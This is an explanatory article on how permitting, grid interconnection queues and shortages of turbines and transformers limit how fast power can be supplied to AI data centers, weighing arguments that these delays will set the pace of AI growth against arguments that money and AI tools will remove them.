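# Permitting, grid connection and equipment shortages as limits on how fast power supply can grow

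## What has to happen before new power reaches a data center

New power for data centers most often stalls at permitting, grid connection and equipment supply. Data centers house computer servers and the machinery that cools them, and the largest ones, which companies build to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), now need as much power as a big city. Before a data center can draw that much power from the public grid, engineers have to study its effect on the network, authorities may have to approve new plants and lines, and manufacturers have to deliver turbines and transformers. In the United States, this usually takes several years longer than building the data center, according to Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026), in *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a report for Congress. Analysts disagree about whether these delays will determine how fast AI grows or whether money and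 better tools will eliminate them.

### Power, energy and the size of the demand

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, measured in watts, and energy is the total it uses over a period, measured in watt-hours. A 1,000-watt heater that runs for two hours uses 2,000 watt-hours, or 2 kilowatt-hours. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. A data center that draws 1 GW continuously uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours (trillion watt-hours) in a year. An average American household uses around 29 kilowatt-hours a day (Ostrovsky 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*), so 1 GW could supply about 800,000 homes.

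A grid can have plenty of energy over the year and still lack power on a hot afternoon. Utilities plan for the few hours of highest demand, in summer heat or on the coldest winter nights. In most other hours, Lawson and colleagues note, the existing American system could serve more customers. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) reports that 42 percent of capacity on the main Texas grid sat idle for half the time in 2024. A data center that runs around the clock adds to peak demand, so the negotiations over connecting one are about gigawatts.

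Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that all the AI chips sold by the major makers through the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. Its researchers multiplied each chip's rated power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. The figure is worldwide and something of a ceiling, because it counts every chip as running at full power at the same time. For comparison, all American data centers together used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of about 22 GW and 4.7 percent of national consumption, according to a Department of Energy study cited by Lawson and colleagues.

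The power capacity of the largest data center site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the record in November 2026 at about 1,037 megawatts (MW, millions of watts), at the New Carlisle campus of Anthropic and Amazon. That figure covers only the computing hardware, and cooling and other losses typically add a fifth or more. The highest projected capacity on the same list is 2,263 MW, which Microsoft's Wisconsin campus should reach in the second quarter of 2028. Doubling every ten months would take the record past 3,500 MW by about then, so either some company starts and finishes a larger site by that date or growth slows.

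American electricity use hardly grew between 2005 and 2023. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office, now forecasts a rise from 4,195 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 to 4,349 billion in 2027, the Arizona Daily Star reported. That is less than 2 percent a year, compared with 5 percent or more at times between the 1950s and the 1970s, when households were buying air conditioners and refrigerators. But the new demand is geographically concentrated. Fifteen states accounted for 80 percent of data center electricity use in 2024 figures from Lawson and colleagues, and data centers used more than a fifth of all electricity in Virginia.

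Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) forecasts that data centers will use between 9.5 and 15.3 percent of the country's electricity by 2030. Such forecasts are hard to separate from connection delays, because a data center that cannot connect uses no electricity. Goldman Sachs, in an analysis that Lawson and colleagues cite, expected only 50 to 60 percent of the data center capacity scheduled for the next year or two to open on time.

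### Who decides what

No single American authority can approve a large power project. High-voltage transmission lines carry electricity from power plants over long distances, and low-voltage distribution lines deliver it to most customers. Utilities run most of these lines. In the early twentieth century, the states gave each utility a monopoly in its territory and in return required it to serve everyone there at rates that a state regulator approved.

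In much of the country, a grid operator now runs the transmission system for many utilities, along with a market where competing plants sell their output. The largest, PJM, covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. ERCOT covers most of Texas. In much of the Southeast, Southwest and Northwest, which have no such operator, utilities run the transmission system themselves.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, and since 2003 it has set the terms on which new power plants connect to the grid. FERC says it does not approve the construction of power plants or regulate retail sales, and that it reviews the sites of transmission lines only in limited circumstances. According to Resources for the Future's *FERC 101*, states and local authorities normally approve new lines, although FERC influences how many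 are proposed through the rates it lets their owners charge. FERC does not regulate ERCOT's wholesale market, because the Texas grid does not exchange power with its neighbors in the way that would bring it under federal law.

States decide which power plants developers may build and where, and they also oversee service to customers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a data center of any size has traditionally counted as a retail customer, like a steel mill. In many states, counties and towns handle siting and land-use permits, so a project with every state and federal approval can still fail at a county zoning meeting.

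The federal part of this arrangement is changing. In June 2026, FERC ordered six grid operators to show that their rules for connecting large loads (very big electricity users) were adequate or propose new ones. Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist point out in *Large Load Reform* that the commission still cannot decide how utilities recover the cost of new equipment from their customers. Some states, meanwhile, have slowed data center development. In July 2026, New York paused state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers for up to a year. In August, the governor of Texas ordered a pause on data center development until officials had audited the projects seeking connection through ERCOT.

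### From an empty field to a working power plant

A developer first secures land. Under rules FERC adopted in 2023, the developer must control 90 percent of the site before requesting a grid connection and all of it by the later engineering study (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, *Queued Up*, 2025). How long this takes depends on the number of landowners, which may be one for a gas plant and dozens for a wind farm.

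A developer's request to connect to the grid puts the project in the interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for studies, an agreement or construction. The grid operator then runs a computer model of the network at peak demand with the new plant added. If a line or transformer overloads in the model, somebody has to pay for a network upgrade, which is new or stronger grid equipment. Operators increasingly study many requests together in a cluster study and divide the cost of shared upgrades among them. The developer decides, based on the estimated cost, whether to stay in the queue. If it stays, a second study works out the physical connection, and the developer gets a second bill. The process ends with an interconnection agreement, a contract that settles who pays for what. The American Public Power Association, citing Berkeley Lab data, reported that the median time from request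 to signed agreement was well over three years in 2025.

Developers can seek permits while the connection studies are under way. A gas plant needs an air permit, usually from a state agency acting under the federal Clean Air Act. For a major new source of pollution, the act gives the agency a year to decide once it has a complete application. A plant on federal land needs approval from the agency that manages the land, and a reactor needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Permitting has no typical duration, unlike connection studies, because the required permits vary by location and technology.

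The developer also needs a buyer for the electricity, lenders, and equipment. The wait for a large gas turbine can now be years. Construction is comparatively quick. Lawson and colleagues, using a supplier's figure, say a gas plant takes one to three years to build if permits and equipment are available. The utility builds the network upgrades in the same period and may finish later than the plant.

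Plants that began operating in the first half of 2026 took a median of 4.8 years to go from connection request to operation, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). This figure covers only completed plants, and developers withdraw most requests.

### Connecting the data center

Data centers follow their own sequence of steps and need not wait for any particular power plant. Most buy electricity from the local utility, which supplies them from the same mix of plants as its other customers. Some sign a power purchase agreement with a specific plant, perhaps hundreds of miles away. The plant feeds the grid and the data center draws from it in a separate transaction, so the agreement doesn't connect either one to the grid any sooner. A smaller group plans on-site power, which is generated on the customer's own side of the meter.

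A developer who wants grid service secures land and local approval and applies to the utility. Engineers check whether the extra demand would endanger supply during peak hours. If it would, the developer waits until the utility and others have built enough lines, substations or power plants. In some regions the whole wait can last up to seven years, according to Majkut and colleagues, though that is not typical.

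The building goes up much faster. The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In its timelines, Epoch AI assumes about 150 days between a finished roof and the first live computers, for fitting out the interior and installing racks and networks. In an extreme case cited by Ostrovsky, Elon Musk's xAI brought a 140 MW site online in 122 days with the help of gas turbines. These build times probably make the process look a little faster than it is, because developers look for places where power is already available and completed sites are disproportionately in those places.

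### What is scarce and what is not

Writers often call these limits "non-physical" because fuel, sunlight and land are not in short supply. The American Public Power Association reported that the EIA expected American gas output of nearly 109 billion cubic feet a day in 2026. In January 2026, the EIA also forecast that solar generation would grow by 21 percent in 2026 and again in 2027, after the addition of almost 70 GW of new capacity. Developers who face long waits in the established data center markets have begun to look for land in rural areas. Power plant developers have also asked to connect more capacity than the entire existing American fleet has.

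The label is loose, since missing transformers and transmission lines are physical shortages. But unlike with an exhausted gas field, people can relieve these shortages by hiring engineers, changing rules or building factories, at whatever speed those things allow. The label also fits some regions badly. A country may have plenty of gas while one of its regions lacks the pipeline capacity to supply another plant, and a new interstate pipeline needs FERC's approval.

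### The critical path

Many steps run at the same time, so the whole process takes less time than the sum of their durations. The finish date depends on the critical path, which is the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another, and only shortening that chain brings the date forward.

A hypothetical plant needs five years for its grid connection, four for its turbine and three for its permits, and all three start on the same day. The plant opens after five years. If a reform cuts the connection to one year, the plant opens only one year sooner, because it still has to wait four years for the turbine. If the turbine instead arrives in three years and the connection still takes five, the opening date doesn't change.

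Delays add up when one step must wait for another. Suppose the five-year connection consists of three years of study and two of construction, and the lender won't pay for a turbine until the developer has signed the interconnection agreement. The developer orders the turbine after three years, it arrives four years later, and the plant opens in year seven, two years later than if the developer had ordered it on the first day. Cutting the study from three years to one would let this developer open in year five. A developer who had ordered on the first day would gain only one year, opening in year four instead of year five. Estimates of what faster studies would achieve therefore depend a good deal on how early developers are willing to order equipment, and a company rich enough to take that risk can open sooner without any reform.

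### Waiting time and throughput

A project's waiting time depends on both the backlog and throughput, the number of projects completed per year. In a steady queue, the average wait is about equal to the backlog divided by yearly throughput, a relationship known as Little's law. If 1,000 projects are waiting and the grid operator completes 200 a year, the expected wait for a project joining the back of the queue is five years.

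A shrinking connection queue is weak evidence of faster building, because queues also shrink when developers withdraw. Suppose 1,000 plants are waiting and the grid operator connects 200 a year, so the expected wait is five years. If the operator doubles its rate to 400 a year, the wait falls to two and a half years and twice as many plants connect each year. If half the developers withdraw instead, the wait falls by the same amount, but the operator still connects only 200 plants a year and the country gains no extra power. In the United States, developers withdrew more than 750 GW of requests in 2025 alone.

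The rule applies to factories too. If a turbine maker ships 100 machines a year and orders rise from 100 to 150 a year, its backlog grows by 50 machines a year. After four years, a new customer has 200 more machines ahead of it and waits two years longer, even though the factory still ships 100 a year. Waits can therefore be long while output is steady or even rising. A country where every project takes five years can still add more power each year than the year before, provided that enough projects start and the later stages have the capacity to handle them.

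## The case that these delays will set the pace of growth

Output can rise even when waits are long, so a list of slow projects does not show that the delays will hold AI back. The case that they will rests on four premises. First, AI and the industries it would drive need electricity in nearly fixed proportion to their output. Second, the slow steps in supplying that electricity depend on law, consent and a few specialized factories, which more intelligence does not replace. Third, removing one delay exposes the next. Fourth, faster building provokes more resistance.

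No author holds all four, and those who hold some of them mean different things by growth. Horton (2026), who spent eight years in the British government's energy department, asks in *AI is going to run out of power* how much computing American companies can install. Cowen (2025), an economist, writes about the growth of the whole economy in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*. A power shortage could badly slow the installation of computers but hardly show up in national income for years.

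### Power in proportion to output

An AI chip running at full speed draws a set amount of power, so with any one generation of hardware, twice the computing needs twice the electricity. The most prominent people who hold that growth depends on the supply of power are technology executives, and Chris Gillett's essay for Works in Progress quotes several. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia expects every future data center to be "power-limited". Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy, and Sam Altman of OpenAI told Congress that the abundance of AI would depend on the abundance of energy. All of them have an interest in persuading governments to make power easier to get. The essay makes the same point about factories. The first phase of the chipmaker TSMC's plant in Arizona will draw 200 MW, and the largest American battery plants draw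 115 MW.

In economics, *The Agentic Economy* (2026) includes energy in its theory of AI growth. It counts computing capacity and energy supply separately, so two countries that adopt AI at the same rate can differ greatly in their capacity to use it if one has a congested grid.

American AI data centers needed about 5 GW in 2025 and are projected to need 50 GW by 2030. Horton calculates that at the same pace they would need 500 GW by 2035, which would take more electricity in a year than all American customers now buy. He sees three possible outcomes. Companies could start investing in far more energy infrastructure now, the country could decide that more capable models are not a priority, or the growth of American AI could slow without anyone having decided that it should.

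*A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) reports figures from the insurance broker Howden that show data center power demand growing by 19 percent a year and the grid by 2 percent. This gap is less alarming than it looks because data centers still use only a small part of American electricity, so their demand can grow quickly for some time before the total has to follow. At Howden's rates, their share would double in about four and a half years.

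AI needs electricity, but not in fixed proportion to its output. If the owner of a 1 GW campus replaces its chips with ones that do twice the work per watt, the campus doubles its output on the same grid connection. Better software can have the same effect. The premise would fail if AI output kept growing at its present rate for several years in regions where the power supply had stalled.

The premise would also fail, at least for a time, if something else were scarcer than power. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) argues that this was true in 2024. AI systems then produced about 125 tokens (words or pieces of words) per person per day, while the available energy could have supported 44,500, so the paper concludes that installed hardware was the limit. But 2024 was before most of the projects now waiting for power. For the economy as a whole, the premise would be weaker still if most of the gains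 came from software and research, which use little electricity for the income they produce, rather than from new factories.

### Law, consent and a few factories

*Heretical thoughts on AI* (Dourado, 2023) contains the plainest statement of the second premise. It considers what AI could do for each of the largest sectors of the American economy. In energy, Dourado wrote, AI could improve the search for resources, the design of turbines and perhaps the chemistry of batteries. But anyone who wanted to build a solar farm, a gas pipeline or a transmission line would still face years of delay, public opposition and lawsuits. Computers and the internet had done little to reduce these obstacles, and Dourado knew of no reason to expect more from AI.

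The argument is that these steps are slow for reasons other than a shortage of analysis. An AI system might draft an environmental study overnight, but it cannot shorten a comment period fixed by statute or sign a lease for a landowner who refuses. Cowen makes the same argument about medicine. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs would still depend on how fast the Food and Drug Administration approved them. He says other constraints could work the same way, including energy, slow adopters and employees who hate AI, and that none of this reflects doubt about what the models can do.

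Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, generalize the point. They call AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects more than the speed of technical progress. They don't regard these limits as permanent, and they argue that people who correctly identify a bottleneck too often stop there instead of asking whether institutions can change to relieve it. Their example is also drug testing, where they would ask what prevents computer simulation from replacing some trials.

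The premise includes factories because their owners have to believe that demand will last before they expand. Power plant developers added more than 200 GW to American grids between 2000 and 2005, Horton recalls, and then new demand disappeared. ABB, one of the largest makers of transformers, closed plants and cut a tenth of the staff in its transformer business, and its chief executive called overcapacity the industry's biggest problem. Manufacturers who remember this are wary of expanding at full speed for AI. Money from customers might reassure them, but a better transformer design would not.

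In Works in Progress, Gillett agrees that the grid connection is the bottleneck but gives little support to the idea that it must remain one. Gillett blames the rule that grid operators study requests in the order they arrive, and calls the solutions simple. Operators could auction some faster study slots and reward plants and data centers that disconnect during the few hours of highest demand. If the rule causes the wait, regulators can change it. Dourado also argued that the stagnation would continue unless people did the political work of removing the obstacles.

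The premise could fail if legislators who saw large gains within reach changed the law much faster than they usually do. It could also fail if an agency or grid operator with the same laws and staff finished whole projects much sooner after adopting AI tools. A shorter study would not be enough if the project then waited longer for a hearing. The same is true if equipment manufacturers expanded as quickly as orders grew once buyers paid in advance.

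The most ambitious challenge to this view comes from *The AI industrial explosion*, which calculates that an economy in which AI and robots did all the work could double in about a year, even allowing for construction time. The limits in that calculation are physical, mainly how fast factories can produce more factories. Someone who expects delays to set the pace of growth can accept the calculation and reply that voters and judges would still decide where the factories were built.

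### One delay behind another

Cowen told The Economist that the stronger AI gets, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, 2025). The constraints he suggests include energy, regulation and slow institutions.

Some energy analysts propose to avoid the grid by running data centers on private networks of solar panels and batteries, which factories can make quickly. Horton accepts that this could work for a 100 MW site. But a site of several gigawatts needs custom-built high-voltage transformers whether or not it connects to the grid, and these have recently taken five years or more to arrive. At that scale, avoiding the grid would replace the wait for a connection with a wait for transformers. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) quotes Jason Tofsky, a Goldman Sachs banker, who used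 the phrase in its title to describe the same prospect.

Economists have a formal version. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model production as a set of tasks that are all essential. They assume an elasticity of substitution below one, meaning that more of one task makes up poorly for a shortage of another. With two equally important inputs, A and P, and an elasticity of one half, their formula reduces to:

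output = 2 / (1/A + 1/P)

Let A be computing and P be power, both starting at 1, so that output is also 1. Ten times as much computing raises output only to about 1.8, and unlimited computing raises it to 2. If power then grows tenfold as well, output rises from 1.8 to 10. The formula therefore supports both sides of the debate. Adding more of one input raises output little while another is scarce, but the gain from relieving that scarcity becomes very large.

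If AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, annual growth in Jones and Tonetti's model reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth eventually explodes, but not until around 2060, after machines have taken over the last weak links, the tasks that hold output back. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise concludes that the large gains have to wait until machines do the vast majority of these tasks. The weak links in these models are tasks that people perform. Approving a permit and negotiating with a landowner are clearly tasks of this kind, while a transformer shortage is only analogous to one.

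*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) lists the conditions for growth to exceed 10 percent a year. Automation must spread quickly through the whole economy, spending must continue on the goods that machines produce, and no scarce physical input can limit growth. Someone must buy the output, and firms must invest to make it. AI must also automate research and not cause cyberattacks that destroy much of the value. Moll and Imas think it extremely unlikely that all of this will happen within 10 to 15 years, and they have bet that growth in American income per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, which would still be at least double the present rate. Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth.

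A long list of conditions can make an outcome look less likely than it is, because some of the conditions tend to be met together. AI that could automate the whole economy, for example, could probably automate research too. The list also doesn't establish that electricity will be the condition that fails. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) describes a survey from spring 2026 in which roughly four in five economists expected life in late 2030 to closely resemble the present. AI experts, experienced forecasters and ordinary members of the public gave that answer about as often, but all of them may have had many reasons besides limits on power supply.

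The next-longest delay limits how much time a reform can save, so its length matters. Every project has a second delay, and showing that one exists doesn't refute the premise. The premise would fail if the total time from application to operation fell year after year while the amount of new power rose, because that would show that the delays behind the first were short.

### More building, more resistance

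According to Goldman Sachs figures that Mills reports, companies canceled or significantly delayed 86 projects between January and October 2026, and 76 of those cases were directly linked to local opposition. Arshad wrote in November that voters had just made it even harder for data centers to get power. Opposition has also reached Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on data centers above 20 MW.

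Local opposition grows partly because more construction sites have more neighbors. Developers who do not want to wait for the grid add to it by installing gas turbines on site, which Horton notes are noisy, pollute the local air and add to carbon emissions. A company that saves two years this way may make it harder for the next company to get a permit in the same state.

Goldman's count cannot establish the premise, though, because cancellations would rise with the number of proposals even if towns were as welcoming as before. A better measure is the share of proposed capacity that opponents stop. If that share held steady or fell while construction accelerated, resistance would be growing no faster than construction. The premise would also weaken if most defeated projects reappeared in a friendlier county a few months later, or if towns regularly dropped their objections in return for tax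 revenue, quieter equipment or lower bills.

### Delay as protection

Many of the people who slow projects down believe some of the delay is worthwhile. A gas plant can run for decades, so its neighbors may reasonably think it is worth spending a year on review to find out what it will emit. The review is often their last good chance to demand pollution controls or another site. Once the plant is running, they have to persuade a regulator or a court to act against a business that already employs people and pays taxes.

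The connection study also protects others on the network. If engineers skipped it, households and hospitals would share the risk of an outage, while the company that connected early would get most of the benefit.

Consumer advocates worry that data centers will raise other customers' bills. Utilities recover the cost of new lines and power plants from their customers over many years, so if a data center never opens, or closes early, the remaining customers may have to pay for equipment that nobody needs. AI Now Institute's *Too Big to Fail* says that Americans are already subsidizing the AI industry in the name of national strategy. It also argues that the "abundance agenda", a political program for building more by removing obstacles to supply, gives large AI companies a convenient way to justify using more energy. *Photons = Tokens* describes the subsidy as a transfer from ratepayers and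 the environment to shareholders: AI companies buy electricity at regulated industrial prices of 7 or 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, pay nothing for much of the environmental damage, and sell their product at whatever price the market will bear. Aluminum smelters and steel mills have long had the same arrangement, but their demand for electricity never grew this fast.

Waiting also gives people time to learn which forecasts were wrong. *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, an essay by the environmental campaigner McKibben, repeats a warning from the energy analyst Amory Lovins. In 1999, the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the nation's electricity by 2020, and that the country therefore needed far more coal-fired power. Data centers, which are only part of information technology, used less than a twentieth of the nation's electricity in 2024. One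 bad forecast from an industry with a financial interest in it does not discredit today's forecasts, but a utility that had built for it would have left its customers with many unnecessary plants. Mills makes a related point about investors, that slower construction could give actual demand time to catch up with spending.

Some people want to delay AI itself. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez cited the environment as well as the safety of new models and their effect on jobs. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can give people valuable time to shape a technology's effects. But they object to preserving existing arrangements for their own sake, and give the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

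The case for review would be much weaker if reviews rarely changed projects, or if the places that built fastest had no more pollution, outages or bill increases than other places. The effect of delays on bills depends on what is delayed. Delaying a data center may spare other customers the cost of new equipment, but delaying a power plant keeps supply short. A consumer advocate could therefore consistently want a slower queue for data centers and a faster one for power plants. Electricity suppliers in PJM's territory paid $14.7 billion in 2025 to secure enough capacity, up from $2.2 billion the year before. Works in Progress reports that the cost would have been 63 percent lower if PJM had connected just 30 percent of the renewable projects that had waited in its queue for five years or more.

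## The case that money and AI will remove the delays

Delay is expensive for AI companies, and some analysts expect them to pay whatever it takes to avoid it. Others expect AI to do the work of the engineers, planners and lawyers whose shortage slows the process, and later to run the factories that make turbines and transformers. The two arguments are independent. Money could bring forward a data center due next year even if AI stopped improving today, and AI that cleared permit backlogs would also help a wind farm developer that couldn't outbid Microsoft.

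### Power is cheap next to chips

In the largest data centers, the AI chips cost about ten times as much as the power, according to Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025). If the price of power tripled, the combined cost of chips and power would rise by about 18 percent. A company that has decided to buy the chips is unlikely to leave them unused to avoid that increase.

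Epoch AI's researchers also conclude that American power supply stayed flat for decades, while China's soared, because American demand stalled. Real electricity prices barely moved over the past twenty years, and they should have climbed if Americans had wanted much more power and failed to build it. The researchers therefore dispute the usual reading of the flat supply as evidence that the United States has forgotten how to build.

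They expect American AI data centers to need 30 to 80 GW by 2030 and ask whether the country could supply 100 GW, about a tenth of its peak capacity. That would mean growth of 2 to 3 percent a year, a rate the country last reached in the 1980s. They look for the power in three places.

Based on their stated plans, GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, two of the three largest gas turbine makers, should together build more than 200 GW of turbines for customers worldwide by 2030. If American buyers' share of each company's turbines matched their share of its revenue the year before (about 40 percent for GE Vernova and 20 percent for Siemens Energy), they would get roughly 70 GW. Grid planners count on only about 80 percent of gas capacity at peak demand, which leaves less than 60 GW for all American uses. Epoch AI thinks AI companies could get more by buying other customers' orders and paying the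 makers to expand.

Solar developers installed 40 GW in 2024, and at that rate they would add 200 GW in five years. Because the sun doesn't always shine, Epoch AI counts only a fifth of this, 40 GW, toward data centers. A solar farm can wait five to seven years for a grid connection, but a data center with its own panels, batteries and backup gas might be running in about two. Land is a difficulty, since 2 GW of panels would cover an area the size of Manhattan. In December 2025, Epoch AI knew of no gigawatt-scale data center that planned to run mainly on solar.

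The last source is the capacity that sits idle outside peak hours. According to a study Epoch AI cites, the existing grid could serve about 76 GW of new data centers if they cut their annual electricity use by 0.25 percent, through partial reductions spread over about 85 hours. A 1 percent cut would raise that to 126 GW. Epoch AI warns that these estimates may be too optimistic because nobody has tried anything like this on such a scale.

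Epoch AI concludes that power shortages will probably add "months — but not years" to construction. Its totals are good evidence that 100 GW could exist by 2030, although other customers will want some of it. They are weaker evidence of how long any one project will wait, which Epoch AI doesn't calculate. The evidence since then is incomplete. The record for the largest site has kept doubling about every ten months, which fits the prediction. But Stargate, the $500 billion program to build data centers for OpenAI, had only 0.3 GW running in April 2026, out of more than 9 GW that Epoch AI projects by 2029.

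### What a year of waiting costs

Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) are analysts at SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research to the AI and energy industries. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, they estimate that an on-site power plant for a 1 GW data center would cost about $5 billion, and that the data center can earn $100 billion a year from selling the output of AI models, with a gross margin above 90 percent. At that margin, the plant would pay for itself in about 20 days.

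Suppose a company can either build such a plant now or wait a year for a grid connection. The table compares the two options at SemiAnalysis's revenue figure and at a tenth of that figure.

| | $100 billion per GW per year | $10 billion per GW per year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost by waiting a year | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Lost revenue compared with the plant's cost | 20 times | 2 times |
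| Revenue needed to cover a $5 billion plant | 18 days | 6 months |
| Revenue needed if the plant costs $10 billion | 5 weeks | 1 year |

At the higher figure, almost any price for the plant is worth paying. At the lower figure, the decision is closer, because a company that waits also postpones some of its spending on chips, staff and fuel, so it loses less than the full revenue. If those savings came to half of the revenue, a year's delay would cost $5 billion, and the plant would only break even. The plant might still be worth having afterward as a backup, though its electricity would often cost much more than the grid's.

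Nine months earlier, Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, also for SemiAnalysis, used the lower figure of $10 billion to $12 billion in annual revenue per GW. They were describing an AI cloud, a business that rents out computers, whereas the $100 billion is for selling what the models produce. They wrote that opening a 400 MW site six months early is worth billions, and even at the lower figure the revenue comes to $2 billion to $2.4 billion.

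OpenAI's accounts also support the lower figure. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026) reports annualized revenue of just over $20 billion on 1.9 GW of capacity, or $10 billion to $11 billion per GW. That average includes computers used for research and for free users, so a gigawatt serving only paying customers would earn more. But the 1.9 GW most likely covers only the computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Adding the power for cooling would lower the revenue per gigawatt.

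The $100 billion figure may hold for the best-used gigawatt in a year when computing is scarce, but it is very unlikely to hold for every gigawatt. If American AI data centers reached 50 GW by 2030 and each gigawatt earned that much, their revenue would be $5 trillion a year, about a sixth of the present American economy. Computing prices would probably fall well before then, which would reduce the value of getting power a year sooner.

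Companies seem willing to pay a lot to get power sooner. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centers, about 20 GW of them placed in the second quarter of 2026. But they expect only about 3 GW of American computing capacity to be running on such power by the end of the year.

### What a higher bid can buy

The argument that money will remove the delays is weakest in assuming that a higher bid produces more power. Often a higher bid only changes who gets power first. When a turbine factory is fully booked, an AI company can buy a utility's place in line, but the utility then goes without. Higher prices lead to more turbines only when the manufacturer expands, which takes time.

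The higher SemiAnalysis figure makes this premise harder to defend. If a gigawatt earns $100 billion a year, no plausible turbine price would deter a buyer, so the companies still waiting must need something that money has not yet bought. Holbrook and colleagues give several examples. Permit delays forced Oracle's Project Jupiter and a Nebius site in New Jersey to switch to less polluting fuel cells. Late pipelines also held up Project Jupiter, and workers are in short supply. Some projects have failed after ordering turbines, which are beginning to appear on a secondary market. The fuel cells partly support the other side, since both companies found an alternative they could buy.

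Developers without a rich parent company have trouble raising the money. Lenders want a long-term contract with a customer, and the customer wants a credible schedule. The developer can't offer that schedule until it has paid deposits on equipment, and it needs the loan to pay them.

The revenue isn't guaranteed either. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has committed to billions of dollars in computing costs while its customers can leave at any time. That risk matters to a lender financing a power plant that will run for decades, even if the plant could pay for itself in a few good months. Epoch AI likewise thinks the important uncertainty is whether companies will keep spending on AI at all.

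### AI in place of scarce specialists

Federal agencies have lost 20 to 30 percent of their permitting jobs since the start of 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need a U.S. Permitting Corps* (July 2026). Those who left include data analysts, environmental scientists and experts in interpreting regulations. If applications are slow because agencies have too few people to read them, AI could help a great deal and would cost much less than human staff.

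How much AI would help depends on why an application waits. Suppose a permit takes 24 months, of which staff spend three working on it. If the other 21 pass because staff are busy with other applications, AI that halves the work on each one would let the office decide twice as many a year. The wait would fall to about 12 months even if the backlog stayed the same size. But if the 21 months go to seasonal wildlife surveys, public comment periods and disputes between agencies, the same AI would save six weeks.

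The American government has a plan for the first kind of delay. The *Permitting Technology Action Plan* (2025), from the White House Council on Environmental Quality, covers reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before deciding on it. Many agencies were still managing these reviews with spreadsheets, email and phone calls. The council told the main permitting agencies to begin adopting software that screens applications, tracks each step of a review and sorts public comments. It also wants them to compare the time staff spend working on a review with the time the review spends waiting, which would help show which kind of delay is more common.

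Some of this automation already exists and doesn't need advanced AI. The Fish and Wildlife Service uses a fixed online questionnaire to determine whether a project qualifies for an outcome the agency has approved in advance. The Council on Environmental Quality says such tools are particularly useful for simpler reviews, such as checking whether a project belongs to a category that agencies have already exempted from detailed study. Long transmission lines rarely qualify for these exemptions, but automating the simpler reviews could give specialists more time for the hard ones.

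The plan also applies only to federal agencies. Utilities, grid operators, states and counties control most of the steps in getting power to a data center, and they would have to adopt similar tools themselves.

The weakest premise of this argument is that a shortage of skilled labor explains most of the waiting. If projects are slow because people disagree about whether to build them, AI may not speed them up, since developers could use it to answer objections overnight but opponents could also use it to write more of them.

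### From better advice to automated factories

Faster reviews would not ease the shortage of turbines and transformers. Some researchers think an "industrial explosion" could ease it, in which AI and robots build factories that build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, describe how it might begin.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It might watch them through phone cameras, advise each one in real time and reorganize factories around what it learned. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double the output of individual workers and triple that of firms, mainly by bringing average workers and firms closer to the best. Office workers moving into manual jobs could double output again, for a total rise in physical output of perhaps tenfold. This stage matters most for present shortages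 because it doesn't require better robots, but some factories would gain less than others. Pandey and colleagues note, for example, that turbine makers are short of heat-resistant blades and the ceramic cores needed to make them. Better instructions on the assembly line would not supply those parts.

Robots take over the physical work in the second stage. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots could then double in about a year, whereas the most recent doubling took six. One of their methods starts from American manufacturing, whose yearly output is worth about half as much as its buildings and machines. If manufacturers turned all of that output into new factories, they could double their capacity in two years, and better management by AI might cut this to one. They warn that some types of equipment may improve more slowly than robots and slow everything else down.

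*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates a similar doubling time for a whole automated economy, using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The data cover 402 American industries in 2017, and the estimate assumes no new technology. The growth comes from reinvestment. Today a company gains little from building a factory it can't staff, but an automated economy could manufacture the workers too.

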